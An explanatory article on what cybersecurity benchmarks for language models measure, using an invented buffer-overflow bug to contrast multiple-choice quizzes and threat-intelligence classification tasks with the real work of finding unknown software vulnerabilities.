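# Security Knowledge Quizzes and Real Bug Finding as Evidence of What Cybersecurity Models Can Do

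## Software vulnerabilities, their public records and how bugs are found

Cybersecurity benchmarks are collections of test tasks with known answers, which developers use to score language models on their command of computer security. Several of the best known are quizzes. CyberMetric consists of multiple-choice questions about security. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) combines a quiz with exercises in threat intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about attackers, their methods and known vulnerabilities. Developers who train a model further on security material often advertise its scores on such tests. Readers may then want to know whether the model can also find software flaws that nobody has reported yet. The strongest models of late 2026 find many such flaws, but the claim that a particular model can do so still needs evidence, and a quiz score is rather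 indirect evidence. The history of a single bug shows why, first as public records describe it and then as the person who found it would have experienced it.

### One bug and its paper trail

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading private data, altering it or putting the system out of action. "Bug" means the same thing here. Suppose that ExampleHub, an invented controller for household lamps, accepts messages over the network, and that one kind of message gives a lamp a new name:

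```c
void set_name(const unsigned char *msg) {  /* 256 bytes from the network */
    char name[16];
    unsigned char len = msg[0];            /* length, chosen by the sender */
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);            /* copy len bytes into name */
    save_name(name, len);
}
```

The first byte of the message gives the length of the name, and `memcpy` copies that many bytes into a 16-byte array. The length can be as high as 255, but the code never checks whether it exceeds 16. If a sender sets it to 200, the program writes 184 bytes past the end of the array, overwriting adjacent memory. That memory may include the address where the program resumes after the function returns, and an attacker who controls this address can sometimes make the controller run their own code. A less skilled attacker can still crash the controller. Adding `if (len > sizeof name) return;` before the copy fixes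 the bug.

Say a researcher notices the missing line and reports it to the maker, who adds it and ships version 2.4. One of them then requests an identifier from the CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international register of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The program authorises several kinds of organisation to assign identifiers, software makers among them. Each identifier, or CVE for short, belongs to a public record of one vulnerability with a short description, which for this bug might run:

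> CVE-1900-1234. ExampleHub before 2.4 copies a lamp name without checking its length, which allows remote attackers to run code or cause a crash through a crafted network message.

The CVE Program reserves numbers beginning with CVE-1900 for invented examples. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require whoever publishes a record to make sure that another public page about the same vulnerability exists by then. So even an obscure bug with a CVE record has at least two texts about it on the internet.

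A copy of the record typically appears within an hour in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, analysts may then read the linked pages, search the web for more information, and add a weakness type, a severity score and a list of affected products, all from public material.

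The type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. A CWE number identifies a kind of flaw, while a CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. The lamp-name bug fits MITRE's *CWE-120*, "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input". It also fits the broader *CWE-787*, "Out-of-bounds Write", which MITRE lists as a parent of CWE-120. Two careful analysts could therefore file this bug under different numbers, and a test that accepts only one would mark the other wrong.

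The severity score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that turns eight judgements into a number from 0 to 10. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the judgements for version 3. Four concern ease of attack: whether the attack can be made over a network, whether it needs special preparation, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something. The fifth is whether the damage can cross a security boundary into other components. The last three are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high.

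Each judgement except the one about boundaries has a fixed numerical value. For the lamp-name bug, which anyone on the network can exploit at will, the ease-of-attack part is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. If an analyst believes the attacker can run code, all three losses are high and the impact part is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. The sum, rounded up to one decimal, is 9.8, which counts as "critical". If another analyst believes the attacker can only crash the controller, the impact part falls to 6.42 × 0.56 and the total to 7.5, which counts as "high". A short description may not settle which analyst is right, and Alam and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate score takes more detail than a CVE description offers.

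Some scores are also easy to guess. Mell and colleagues report that in January 2021 the NVD held 73,446 vulnerabilities with version 3.1 scores, and that 9,979 of them had exactly the set of judgements that gives the lamp-name bug its 9.8. Someone who always answered with that set, without reading the descriptions, would have been right nearly 14% of the time.

CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Since 15 April 2026, the institute has promptly added details only to priority records, such as those for flaws that attackers are known to exploit or flaws in software the federal government uses. The record of a flaw in a lamp controller would probably wait, though the controller's maker could supply the type and score itself.

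The researcher may publish a blog post that explains the code and includes a message that crashes the controller. If ExampleHub is open source, its change history shows the function before and after the repair. A teacher may turn the bug into an exercise. The flawed code, the corrected code, the bug's description, type and score, and a working attack are then all online, and any of them can end up in a language model's training data.

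### Training data and the knowledge cutoff

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on adjustable values called parameters, often billions of them. In pretraining, developers feed the model vast amounts of text and gradually adjust the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns patterns that carry over to new text, including patterns in program code. It can also memorize particular passages, especially ones that recur often. A correct answer about a published bug may come from learned patterns or from memorized text, and we cannot tell which from the answer alone.

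Continued pretraining repeats pretraining on a narrower body of text. A base model, which has only been pretrained, does not follow instructions reliably. Fine-tuning trains a model on smaller sets of examples of the behaviour developers want, such as instructions paired with good responses.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the technology company Cisco continued pretraining Llama 3.1-8B, a general model with about 8 billion parameters, on about 5 billion tokens of security text. The team distilled this text from 4 tebibytes of raw web data. They tried simple filters for low-quality pages, but dropped most of the filters after finding that they discarded pages from the CVE database. They had already decided against filtering an existing web collection, partly because a common test for English text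 would have excluded CVE descriptions.

These decisions were sensible because Kassianik and colleagues wanted a model with core security knowledge, and they state that they did not design or optimise it for coding tasks. But the decisions also mean that text about published vulnerabilities is part of what distinguishes the new model from its parent. The new model can't necessarily reproduce any given vulnerability record, but a test built from such records may favour it for reasons that have little to do with analysing code.

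One safeguard is to test a model on material from after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which little or nothing entered its training data. Alam and colleagues included 30 pieces of malware from 2024 in one of their exercises because the information was newer than the cutoffs of the models they tested.

A fix often becomes public before the CVE record does, so the date to compare with the model's training cutoff is that of the first public trace of the bug. Further training can also move the cutoff. If Cisco's engineers train a model from last year on text from this spring, the resulting model has a cutoff of this spring, even if the parent model's documentation gives an earlier date. A model with web search can also look up records published after its cutoff.

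### The work of finding an unknown bug

Now take away the report, the record and the blog post. ExampleHub has perhaps 200,000 lines of code, `set_name` is one function among thousands, and nobody knows that anything is wrong with it. To find the bug, a person or a model has to get through roughly these steps:

1. Choose where to look. Nobody can study every line with equal attention. Code that handles data from strangers is a good place to begin, and in ExampleHub that means the functions that process network messages.

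2. Form a hypothesis about a flaw. It should be specific enough to be wrong: "`len` comes from the sender, and nothing limits it to 16 before the copy."

3. Check that an attacker's input can reach the flaw. This usually means reading other parts of the program. If the code that receives messages already throws away any name longer than 16 bytes, `set_name` is safe as it stands. If the only names that reach it come from a settings file that the owner writes, the overflow is real but may give an attacker nothing. Under the CVE Program's rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

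4. Build a trigger, an input that makes the program show the bug when it runs. Here a rename message with 200 in its length byte and 200 bytes of filler would do. In real software the input may also need a valid header, a correct checksum or a particular series of earlier messages.

5. Confirm the bug by running the program on the trigger. A crash is easy to see, but a write that goes one byte too far can pass without any visible effect. Testers therefore often compile the program with extra memory checks that halt it at the first illegal write. These checks have limits, which GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a republished copy of the catalogue, points out: they work only if some input reaches the faulty code, and they report the error without the original mistake behind it. Someone still has to trace the bad write back to the missing comparison.

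6. Check that the bug is new. The finder searches the CVE records, the project's list of reported problems and its change history. A second kind of message that reaches the same missing check is not a second vulnerability if one repair cures both. The CVE Program's rules call for separate identifiers when flaws can be fixed independently, and for a single one when that is uncertain. Claims about how many bugs a model has found depend a good deal on this kind of counting.

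The order can vary. A fuzzer, a program that runs another program on millions of slightly altered inputs, may cause a crash before anyone has a hypothesis, and the finder then works backwards from the trigger to the flaw. In either order, success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a model might quickly flag possible missing length checks but be very bad at working out which of them an attacker can reach.

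### The same bug as a quiz question

A multiple-choice question about the lamp-name bug could look like this:

> A program copies data from a network message into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length of the data. Which type of weakness is this?
>
> A. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79)
> B. Buffer copy without checking size of input (CWE-120)
> C. SQL injection (CWE-89)
> D. Use after free (CWE-416)

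The answer is B, and a reader who has never seen a line of C could pick it, because the question nearly repeats the name of the weakness. Whoever wrote the question has already chosen where to look, found the flaw and established that the data comes from the network. The respondent only has to label the flaw, and doesn't need to build a trigger, run anything or ask whether the bug is new. With a real bug, the people who file the records do this labeling after someone has found the bug.

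If the question showed the C function instead of the description, the respondent would at least have to notice the missing comparison, although the question would still point to the right six lines and the four options would give a strong hint. A model without access to the record could answer a question such as "Which type of weakness is CVE-1900-1234?" only by recalling the answer or guessing, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

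A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to assess things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language models and separates several aspects of it. One is content validity, which concerns whether the tasks in a test represent all the important aspects of the ability. Others concern whether scores correlate with results on tests of similar abilities, and only with those. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

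A test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. The question above is a fair, if easy, test of whether a model knows the common types of weakness. It has poor content validity as a test of bug finding because it covers none of the six steps. A test can still predict an ability without resembling it, so if models with higher quiz scores also tended to find more bugs, a buyer could reasonably treat the quiz as a quick first indication of bug-finding ability.

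Such a correlation might hold among general models only because the better ones are better at most things, and it might not hold for a model that developers have trained further on security text. Training on five billion tokens of CVE pages, standards and threat reports could well improve a model's answers about weakness types without making it better at tracing an attacker's input through unfamiliar code.

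## What a multiple-choice security quiz measures

CyberMetric is a useful quiz to examine because its makers documented how they wrote the questions and tested some of them on people. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues describe four versions in *CyberMetric* (2024), with 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 questions. Each question has four options and one correct answer. An advertised "CyberMetric score" can refer to any of the four versions, which differ in how thoroughly experts checked the questions and how much luck can affect the score.

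### Writing the questions

Tihanyi and colleagues started with more than 100,000 pages of standards, research papers, public books and internet protocol specifications. They extracted the text, dropped parts such as prefaces and reference lists, and cut the rest into chunks of 8,000 tokens. They then had GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, write ten questions from each chunk, which produced 11,000 questions.

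Several rounds of checking followed. Another language model, Falcon-180B, filtered out 1.7% of the questions for errors of language or sense, and people removed a further 2.3%. Software then flagged 230 questions for grammar, and Falcon was used to find questions that make no sense without their source, such as those that refer to "Figure 1". These checks left 10,470 questions. Three more models checked the official answers, and human experts reviewed every question that a model had flagged. Some had several correct answers, some came from a mistaken source, and some had answers that were out of date. For example, the dominant web server was Apache in 2015 but Nginx by 2024. This phase took more than 200 hours of expert time. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 200 to 300 of the final 10,000 questions (2 to 3%) are still faulty.

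The procedure could miss an error in a source if all the checking models had learned the same error, because none of them would flag the question and an expert might never look at it. The sets of 80 and 500 questions are safer, since experts with at least ten years' experience verified all of their answers. An independent audit supports this. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran eight security benchmarks on ten models and flagged every question on which at least half the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. They flagged none of the questions in CyberMetric's set of 500.

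The mix of topics reflects the documents. Half of the 10,000 questions fall into three groups: 2,000 come from NIST guidelines and internet protocol documents, 1,500 cover information security and its governance, and 1,500 cover compliance and disaster recovery. Another 1,500 cover cryptography, 1,500 cover cloud security and identity management, and 1,000 cover network security. The remaining 1,000 cover penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to expose weaknesses. This group is the closest to bug finding, but none of the groups covers reading source code.

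One question is "What is the CIDR notation equivalent for the subnet mask 255.255.248.0?" The answer is /21, the number of ones at the start of the mask in binary, and many 2024 models got it wrong without a calculating tool. Another is "What is the primary goal of an Information Security Governance strategy?" At most a quarter of the people who took the quiz chose the official answer, which is no better than guessing. A question this general has several defensible answers, and the official one probably depends on the wording of the document GPT-3.5 was working from.

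Berriche and colleagues had four language models sort a sample of questions into those that need a single fact or definition and those that need analysis of some material. The models classified more than 95% of the CyberMetric questions, by majority vote, as needing only a fact or definition.

### People and a chatbot on the same 80 questions

Tihanyi and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to answer the 80-question set without help. They report an average of 72% for the 19 people with security experience, although the individual scores they list average 75%. The nine beginners averaged 47%. The best participant, who holds a doctorate and several professional certificates, got 71 questions right (88.75%). Among people, quiz scores track experience, but only loosely, because one experienced participant scored below four of the beginners.

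The other two volunteers had never worked in security but scored 87.5% and 83.75%, and 92% of their wrong answers matched those of GPT-3.5. Both admitted to using the model, so the researchers excluded them.

With a chatbot's help, a novice matched the second-best score in the study. The questions cover facts in published documents, so anyone who can look up or remember those documents can answer them. This is no defect in a test of knowledge. A high score is also decent indirect evidence of a person's practical skill, because someone who knows the NIST guidance by heart has usually spent years in the job. It is weaker evidence for a language model, which can learn the same guidance without ever having tested a program. And no document contains the answer when the task is to find the missing length check in ExampleHub before anyone has reported it.

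### When the score reflects the answer format

Scores also depend on whether a model replies in the format the scoring program expects. Meta's base model Llama-3-8B scored 36% on the 10,000 questions, while the version Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 71%. This kind of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to respond and is unlikely to have doubled its knowledge of security. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 4.8%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the scoring program almost certainly failed to recognise most of its replies as answers.

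Berriche and colleagues saw this happen when they ran the 500-question set on their ten newer models. CyberMetric's published code prompts the model to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. The code then searches the reply for "ANSWER:" followed by A, B, C or D, and counts anything else as wrong. Google's Gemma-4 repeated the placeholder X instead of choosing a letter on 404 questions and scored 4%. An instruction-tuned version of Cisco's security model returned nothing on 490 questions and scored 1%. *RedSage* (2026), a paper about another security-trained model, reports a score of 83% for the same Cisco model on the same questions. After Berriche and colleagues reworded the prompt and used a language model to read the replies, all ten models scored between 85% and 96%.

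Even with a sound prompt, testers have to choose how to read an answer. They can let the model write a reply and search it for a letter, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four options. On RedSage-Bench, a quiz of 30,000 questions, Gemma-4 scored 46% on written replies and 87% on probabilities, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 86% and 59%. Neither method is right for every model, so a table that mixes scores from both is hard to interpret.

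The code for the SecEval quiz limits each reply to five tokens, but the server that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The scoring program then treated stray letters in the error messages as answers and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

On 500 questions, a blind guesser would rarely score below 21%, so a result well under 25% points to a broken test. Formatting problems are harder to notice when the score still looks respectable. One model in the audit scored 17% on CyberMetric when it always chose the most likely next token and 57% when it sampled its words at random, but at least 85% after the repair. Anyone relying on a quiz score should ask what share of the replies the scoring program could not read.

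### Guessing and sampling error

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks blindly among four options on the rest. Its expected score is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

*k* = (*p* − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 90% corresponds to knowing about 87% of the answers, and the beginners' 47% to knowing about 29%. Phi-3-mini's 4.8% gives minus 27%, which is impossible for a share of answers known and confirms that the model was not simply guessing.

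The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing. Someone who could rule out two of the four options on every question and guessed between the other two would score about 50%, which the formula would convert to knowing a third of the answers. The formula also assumes that each question has one correct option. In SecEval, 927 questions have several, and an answer is marked correct only if it matches the exact set. A random guess among the 15 possible sets of one to four options would be right about 7% of the time.

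Luck matters in another way too. A quiz is a sample of the questions its makers might have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* questions. At 90% accuracy it works out as follows:

| Number of questions | Standard error | A one-point lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|
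| 80 | 3.4 points | less than one |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 5 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 100 |

The plausible values for a model's true accuracy lie roughly within two standard errors of its score, so a score of 90% on the 80-question set is consistent with a true accuracy of about 83% to 97%. Correcting for guessing doesn't help to tell models apart, because it multiplies both the gaps between scores and their standard errors by 4/3.

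When two models take the same quiz, their scores differ only because of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose these make up 7% of the questions. On the 500-question set, a one-point lead could then mean that model A alone was right on 20 questions and model B alone on 15. If each of those 35 questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. On 2,000 questions, the same lead means a split of 80 to 60, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. On 10,000 questions, the split is 400 to 300, which is too uneven for luck in the choice of questions to be a serious explanation.

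But the 10,000-question set also contains those 200 or 300 faulty questions, and a lead of 100 could come from them. A model that had learned from the same outdated material used for the official answers would gain points on them. Tihanyi and colleagues also saw the same model's score vary by up to three or four points between runs, because the model chose its words partly at random.

A narrow lead can mean little. In Berriche and colleagues' results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by four questions out of 500 when both models always chose their most likely next token, and by two when they sampled. A one-point lead deserves attention only if both models answered the same several thousand questions under the same conditions, preferably more than once, and if few of the official answers are wrong.

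### Other quizzes, and newer scores

For *SecEval*, Guancheng Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write over 2,000 questions from sources including university course material, documentation for Apple, Android and Windows, guides to testing web and mobile applications, and the CWE catalogue. The quiz deals more directly with software than CyberMetric does, but only 48 questions are labelled "memory safety", the lamp-name bug's topic.

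*SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is far larger, with 44,823 multiple-choice questions, most of them from a public question-writing contest. About 80% are in Chinese. GPT-4 labelled 91% of the questions as tests of retained knowledge and the rest as tests of logical reasoning. One of the reasoning questions describes an organisation that shuts down a vulnerable file-transfer service, and asks whether this counts as reducing, avoiding, transferring or accepting the risk. Answering it takes some inference, but mainly requires knowing the vocabulary of risk management. Berriche and colleagues found that only 661 of SecBench's English multiple-choice questions are public.

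SecBench also has 3,087 questions that require a short written answer, which another model grades. The models' scores differed more on these questions than on the multiple-choice ones, and their ranking changed. Most of the benchmark's makers work at Tencent, whose Hunyuan-Turbo model had the highest multiple-choice score, 94%. On written answers it scored 82, behind OpenAI's o1-preview with 89.

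The computer security part of MMLU, a widely used general benchmark, has 100 questions, so a lead of one percentage point is a single question. The questions have been online for years. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*, Keppler, Kunz and colleagues compared models' scores on them with scores on less widely copied exam questions from the network equipment maker Cisco. Mistral Large 2, Qwen 2 and Phi-3 did suspiciously well on the MMLU questions, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting, possibly because test questions had leaked into the training data.

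Scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, but they are a useful baseline. The table compares published results for models of the GPT-4 generation with the results *RedSage* reports for GPT-5. The two SecBench figures come from different selections of its English questions.

| Quiz | GPT-4 generation | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 93.4% (GPT-4o) | 95.6% |
| SecEval | 79.1% (GPT-4-turbo) | 83.0% |
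| SecBench, English questions | 83.2% (GPT-4o) | 87.5% |
| MMLU Computer Security | 86% (GPT-4) | 86% |

These are small gains for a new generation of models, and CyberMetric leaves hardly any room for more. In May 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 96.0% on its 500 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.8%, or 20 and 16 wrong answers. Some of the apparent room for improvement on SecEval may come from wrong official answers and strict scoring. Berriche and colleagues flagged 216 of its questions because at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one. When they checked most of the flagged questions from all eight benchmarks against authoritative sources, about a quarter of the official answers were wrong. Models also lose points because they must give the exact set of correct options. On questions with several correct options, eight of the ten models gave only one letter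 between 10% and 33% of the time.

*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) presents a harder quiz of 11,050 questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions, and people spent 672 hours reviewing them, or between three and four minutes per question. They cover facts, underlying principles and practical procedures. GPT-4o scored highest of the 12 models tested, at 85.4%.

### Harder questions

If strong models already answer nearly every question on a quiz correctly, an obvious remedy is to ask harder questions. For *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) collected 437 practice questions for professional certificates from public exam-preparation websites, reviewed the answers by hand, and tested 45 models. Of these questions, 200 cover Cisco networking, 141 cover the products of the security company Fortinet, 43 cover the general principles of securing industrial control systems,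 and 53 cover ISA/IEC 62443, a family of formal standards for such systems.

On the 80-question CyberMetric, included for comparison, GPT-3.5 scored 95.0% and GPT-5, released several years later, scored 97.5%, a difference of two questions. The Cisco questions do separate the two models, which scored 67.0% and 85.5%. On the Fortinet questions they scored 51.8% and 53.2%, and no model scored above 62.4%.

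Among models of known size, larger ones generally scored higher, but newer small models have caught up with older large ones. Qwen3 14B averages about 70% over the four groups of questions, as does the older Llama 3.1 405B, which has 29 times as many parameters. Newer generations did not always score higher. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 73.6% on the 53 ISA/IEC questions, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81.1%, but that is a difference of only four answers and could easily be chance.

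Keppler and colleagues also sorted the questions into thirds by how many models answered them correctly. On the hardest third of the Fortinet and ISA/IEC questions, even the largest models scored below 40%. The sorting partly explains these low scores, since questions land in the hardest third because models miss them. Accuracy on the hardest ISA/IEC questions also barely rose with model size, which is more informative.

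Those questions cover details such as which activities belong to the "assess" phase of a security lifecycle, or which routing rules take precedence in a Fortinet product. Keppler and colleagues suspect that models do badly on them because web text contains little proprietary documentation and few formal standards. If so, many of these questions are hard because their answers are obscure. The hardest Cisco questions, however, combine several constraints and require some working out, and larger models did do better on these.

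The researchers also tried to restore the gaps between models by deleting every question that at least two of three small models could answer, which left 220 of the 437. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost little accuracy on this version, while Qwen2.5 7B dropped by 25 points. This kind of filtering separates strong models from weak ones more clearly, but it raises the standard error from 2.2 to 3.1 points at 70% accuracy.

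### Reasonable uses of a quiz

A quiz is an easy way to check declarative knowledge, meaning facts that someone can state, across many topics. Some buyers need to test exactly that. A company that wants an assistant to answer staff questions about security standards and compliance could treat a high CyberMetric score as fairly direct evidence of the knowledge the job requires, since half the questions cover those topics.

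For someone who wants a bug finder, the quiz is more useful for ruling models out. Even models with about 8 billion parameters scored at least 85% on the 500 questions once Berriche and colleagues had fixed the answer format. If a new model scores 60% under the same conditions, it probably lacks basic vocabulary and concepts, so there is little reason to pay for a more expensive test. Running the quiz before and after further training can also show whether the training damaged the model's existing knowledge.

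A developer who advertises high scores on five quizzes may have shown little more than one who advertises a single high score. Berriche and colleagues compared ten models on 23 tasks from the eight benchmarks, including CTIBench's multiple-choice part, and found that a single common factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores. Ten models is a small sample, however.

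## What threat-intelligence benchmarks measure

CTIBench is closer to a security analyst's daily work than CyberMetric is. Only one of its five tasks is a quiz. In the other four, a model reads a short text about a vulnerability or an attack and classifies it. Alam and colleagues designed those four tasks to test reasoning and problem solving, so a good score seems to be evidence of analytical skill. Whether it is also evidence of bug finding, and how strong, depends on what the text already reveals.

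| Task | Input | Expected output | Items | Score | Best result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Question with four options | One letter | 2,500 | Share correct | 71.0% (GPT-4) |
| Weakness type | CVE description | One CWE number | 1,000 | Share correct | 72.0% (GPT-4) |
| Severity | CVE description | The eight CVSS judgements | 1,000 | Average distance from the official score | 1.09 points (Gemini 1.5) |
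| Attack techniques | Description of a piece of malware | List of technique numbers | 60 | F1, from 0 to 1 | 0.64 (GPT-4) |
| Attribution | Report on an attack, with names removed | Name of the group behind it | 50 | Share correct | 52% (GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B) |

The other two models tested were GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3 8B. All five are long out of date.

### The ATT&CK catalogue

Three of the five tasks draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers have done in real break-ins. It groups their behaviour by tactic, the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as getting into a network or staying there. Each tactic has numbered techniques for achieving that aim. For example, T1113 is screen capture, and T1486 is encrypting data to disrupt a victim's work. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques, such as T1059.001 for running commands through PowerShell, a Windows tool. ATT&CK also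 lists countermeasures, which have their own numbers.

ATT&CK classifies what attackers do, whereas CWE classifies flaws in software. If an attacker on the internet used ExampleHub's missing length check to break into a lamp controller, an analyst would record the break-in as T1190, "Exploit Public-Facing Application". Whatever the attacker did next, such as stealing passwords or recording audio, would go under further techniques. A break-in through a different flaw, such as SQL injection, can also be recorded as T1190, so someone could know ATT&CK by heart and still know little about flaws in code.

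### The quiz

GPT-4o wrote most of the quiz questions from ATT&CK, CWE and other reference pages. Alam and colleagues checked about 3,000 of them by hand against the source pages, dropped the ambiguous ones and corrected wrong answers. They report a final total of 2,500 questions, but their breakdown adds up to only 2,400: 1,578 from MITRE (apparently mostly ATT&CK), 750 from CWE, 40 from public quizzes and 32 from standards and frameworks. The total is probably right and the breakdown incomplete, because their project page gives 4,610 examples for the whole benchmark, which matches the sum of the five tasks only if the quiz has 2,500 questions.

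The researchers also ran the quiz with an instruction to reason before answering. GPT-4's score rose from 71.0% to 71.8%, GPT-3.5 gained five points, and Llama 3 8B lost more than five. The researchers suggest that reasoning didn't consistently help because the quiz relies mainly on memorization.

All five models missed the same 293 questions, nearly 12% of the total. Many of these concern countermeasures or the tools and techniques that attackers use. In one sample question published by Alam and colleagues, the model has to pick the ATT&CK number for "System Information Discovery" from T1425, T1426, T1427 and T1428. The answer is T1426, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it has never seen it. Another question is about which strategy aims to create a list of allowed inputs. All five models chose "Use canonicalized data", but the official answer is "Assume all input is malicious",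 which presumably follows the wording of the source page. Missing such a question is little evidence of a weakness.

### From a description to a type of weakness

The weakness-type task looks more relevant to bug finding, since the input is a real vulnerability and the output is the kind of mistake behind it. Alam and colleagues explain it with an example from MITRE's guidance, CVE-2018-15506, a flaw in the media-streaming program BubbleUPnP. An XML document can refer to outside files, and if a program fetches them without restriction, an attacker can use a crafted document to read files on the victim's machine. According to the CVE description, the program "is vulnerable to an XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack", and the rest of the description lists what attackers could do with the flaw.

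By MITRE's reasoning, the analyst ignores the sentences about consequences, which rarely help to identify a weakness, and searches the CWE catalogue for "XXE". The search returns CWE-611, "Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference", which is the right answer because its entry lists XXE as an alternate term.

Alam and colleagues call this a very nuanced task that requires a deep understanding of CVE descriptions and the CWE catalogue. Their example, a vulnerability in BubbleUPnP, hardly supports that. The description already names the attack, so the analyst can find the CWE number with a text search, without looking at the software's code.

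Other descriptions reveal just as much. One, for the Tenda AC10 router, lists two affected versions, the faulty function (`fromSetSysTime`), the input that triggers the flaw (`timeZone`) and the type of flaw, a stack-based buffer overflow. It also states that an attacker can exploit the flaw remotely. The description summarizes what the finder worked out, so a model can read it and answer with a CWE number without having to find the bug itself.

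A model's score also depends partly on how much the finder wrote in the description. Four of the five models became more accurate as descriptions got longer, up to a peak at 54 to 69 words, and then less accurate on the longest ones, possibly because a long description can fit several types of weakness.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models (2025)*, a paper about another family of security-trained models, interprets strong performance on this task more favourably, as a sign of reasoning grounded in documents rather than "superficial keyword matches". This is true of some items. For example, one description in the sample from Alam and colleagues concerns CrateDB, a database whose import function lets logged-in attackers load the contents of arbitrary files. The official answer is CWE-22, which covers failures to confine file paths to a permitted folder. The description doesn't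 contain that term, so a model has to infer it.

Only Llama 3 8B, the weakest model overall, got that item right. GPT-4 chose improper access control and Llama 3 70B chose external control of a file name or path, and neither answer is absurd. A worse item, about a SonicWall management system, gives little information beyond the fact that a remote user can get in with an existing SSH key (a kind of login credential). The official answer is CWE-1188, an insecure default, and all five models missed it. Two answered CWE-798, hard-coded credentials, which fits the description at least as well. So the easy items often contain the answer, and some of the hard ones don't give enough information to choose between reasonable answers.

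We could find out how much keywords contribute by running a plain text search on the same 1,000 descriptions and comparing its score with the models'. Alam and colleagues compared only language models. Their descriptions date from 2024, after the models' knowledge cutoffs, but that doesn't prevent a model from picking the answer out of the description when it appears there.

### From a description to a severity score

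For the severity task, a model chooses a value for each of the eight CVSS judgements, and a program calculates the score. The Tenda description doesn't reveal whether the attacker must log in to the router first. The official record has "none" for privileges required, and with the other judgements this gives the same 9.8 as the lamp-name bug. Suppose a model assumes instead that the attacker needs an ordinary account. The value for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and the ease-of-attack part becomes:

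8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

Adding the impact part, 5.87, gives 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. Changing a single judgement therefore lowers the score by one point and moves the vulnerability from "critical" to "high". Someone with only the description has to guess whether the attack requires a login, while someone with the router could find out by trying the attack without logging in.

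Gemini 1.5 had the lowest average error in the 2024 paper, 1.09 points, which is slightly larger than the error from this one judgement. GPT-4's average error was 1.31 points, and Llama 3 70B's was 1.83. The models were fairly good at judging whether an attack works over a network, needs special conditions or requires a user to do something. They did worse on privileges, on whether damage crosses a security boundary, and on losses of confidentiality and integrity, which Alam and colleagues attribute to the lack of detail in many descriptions. All five models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it.

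The average error can also hide mistakes. Another item in the sample from Alam and colleagues concerns a flaw that lets a highly privileged local user disable a device. The official answer is a high loss of availability and no loss of integrity, but GPT-3.5 answered with a high loss of integrity and no loss of availability. The CVSS formula gives both kinds of loss the same weight, so both answers score 4.4 and GPT-3.5's error is zero, even though it misread what the bug does.

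Four of the five models exactly matched the official answer for the Tenda router. But that answer is a very common set of judgements, the same set that gave the lamp-name bug its 9.8, so the models may have matched it partly by defaulting to a common answer.

### Techniques and culprits

The two remaining tasks are about attacks rather than vulnerabilities. In one, the model reads a description of malware and lists the ATT&CK techniques it uses. The prompt includes the full list of technique numbers. The example in the paper is Janicab, a program that attacked Apple computers. It recorded audio (T1123), took screenshots (T1113), used a scheduled task to keep itself running (T1053) and carried a valid Apple developer signature to get past security checks (T1553).

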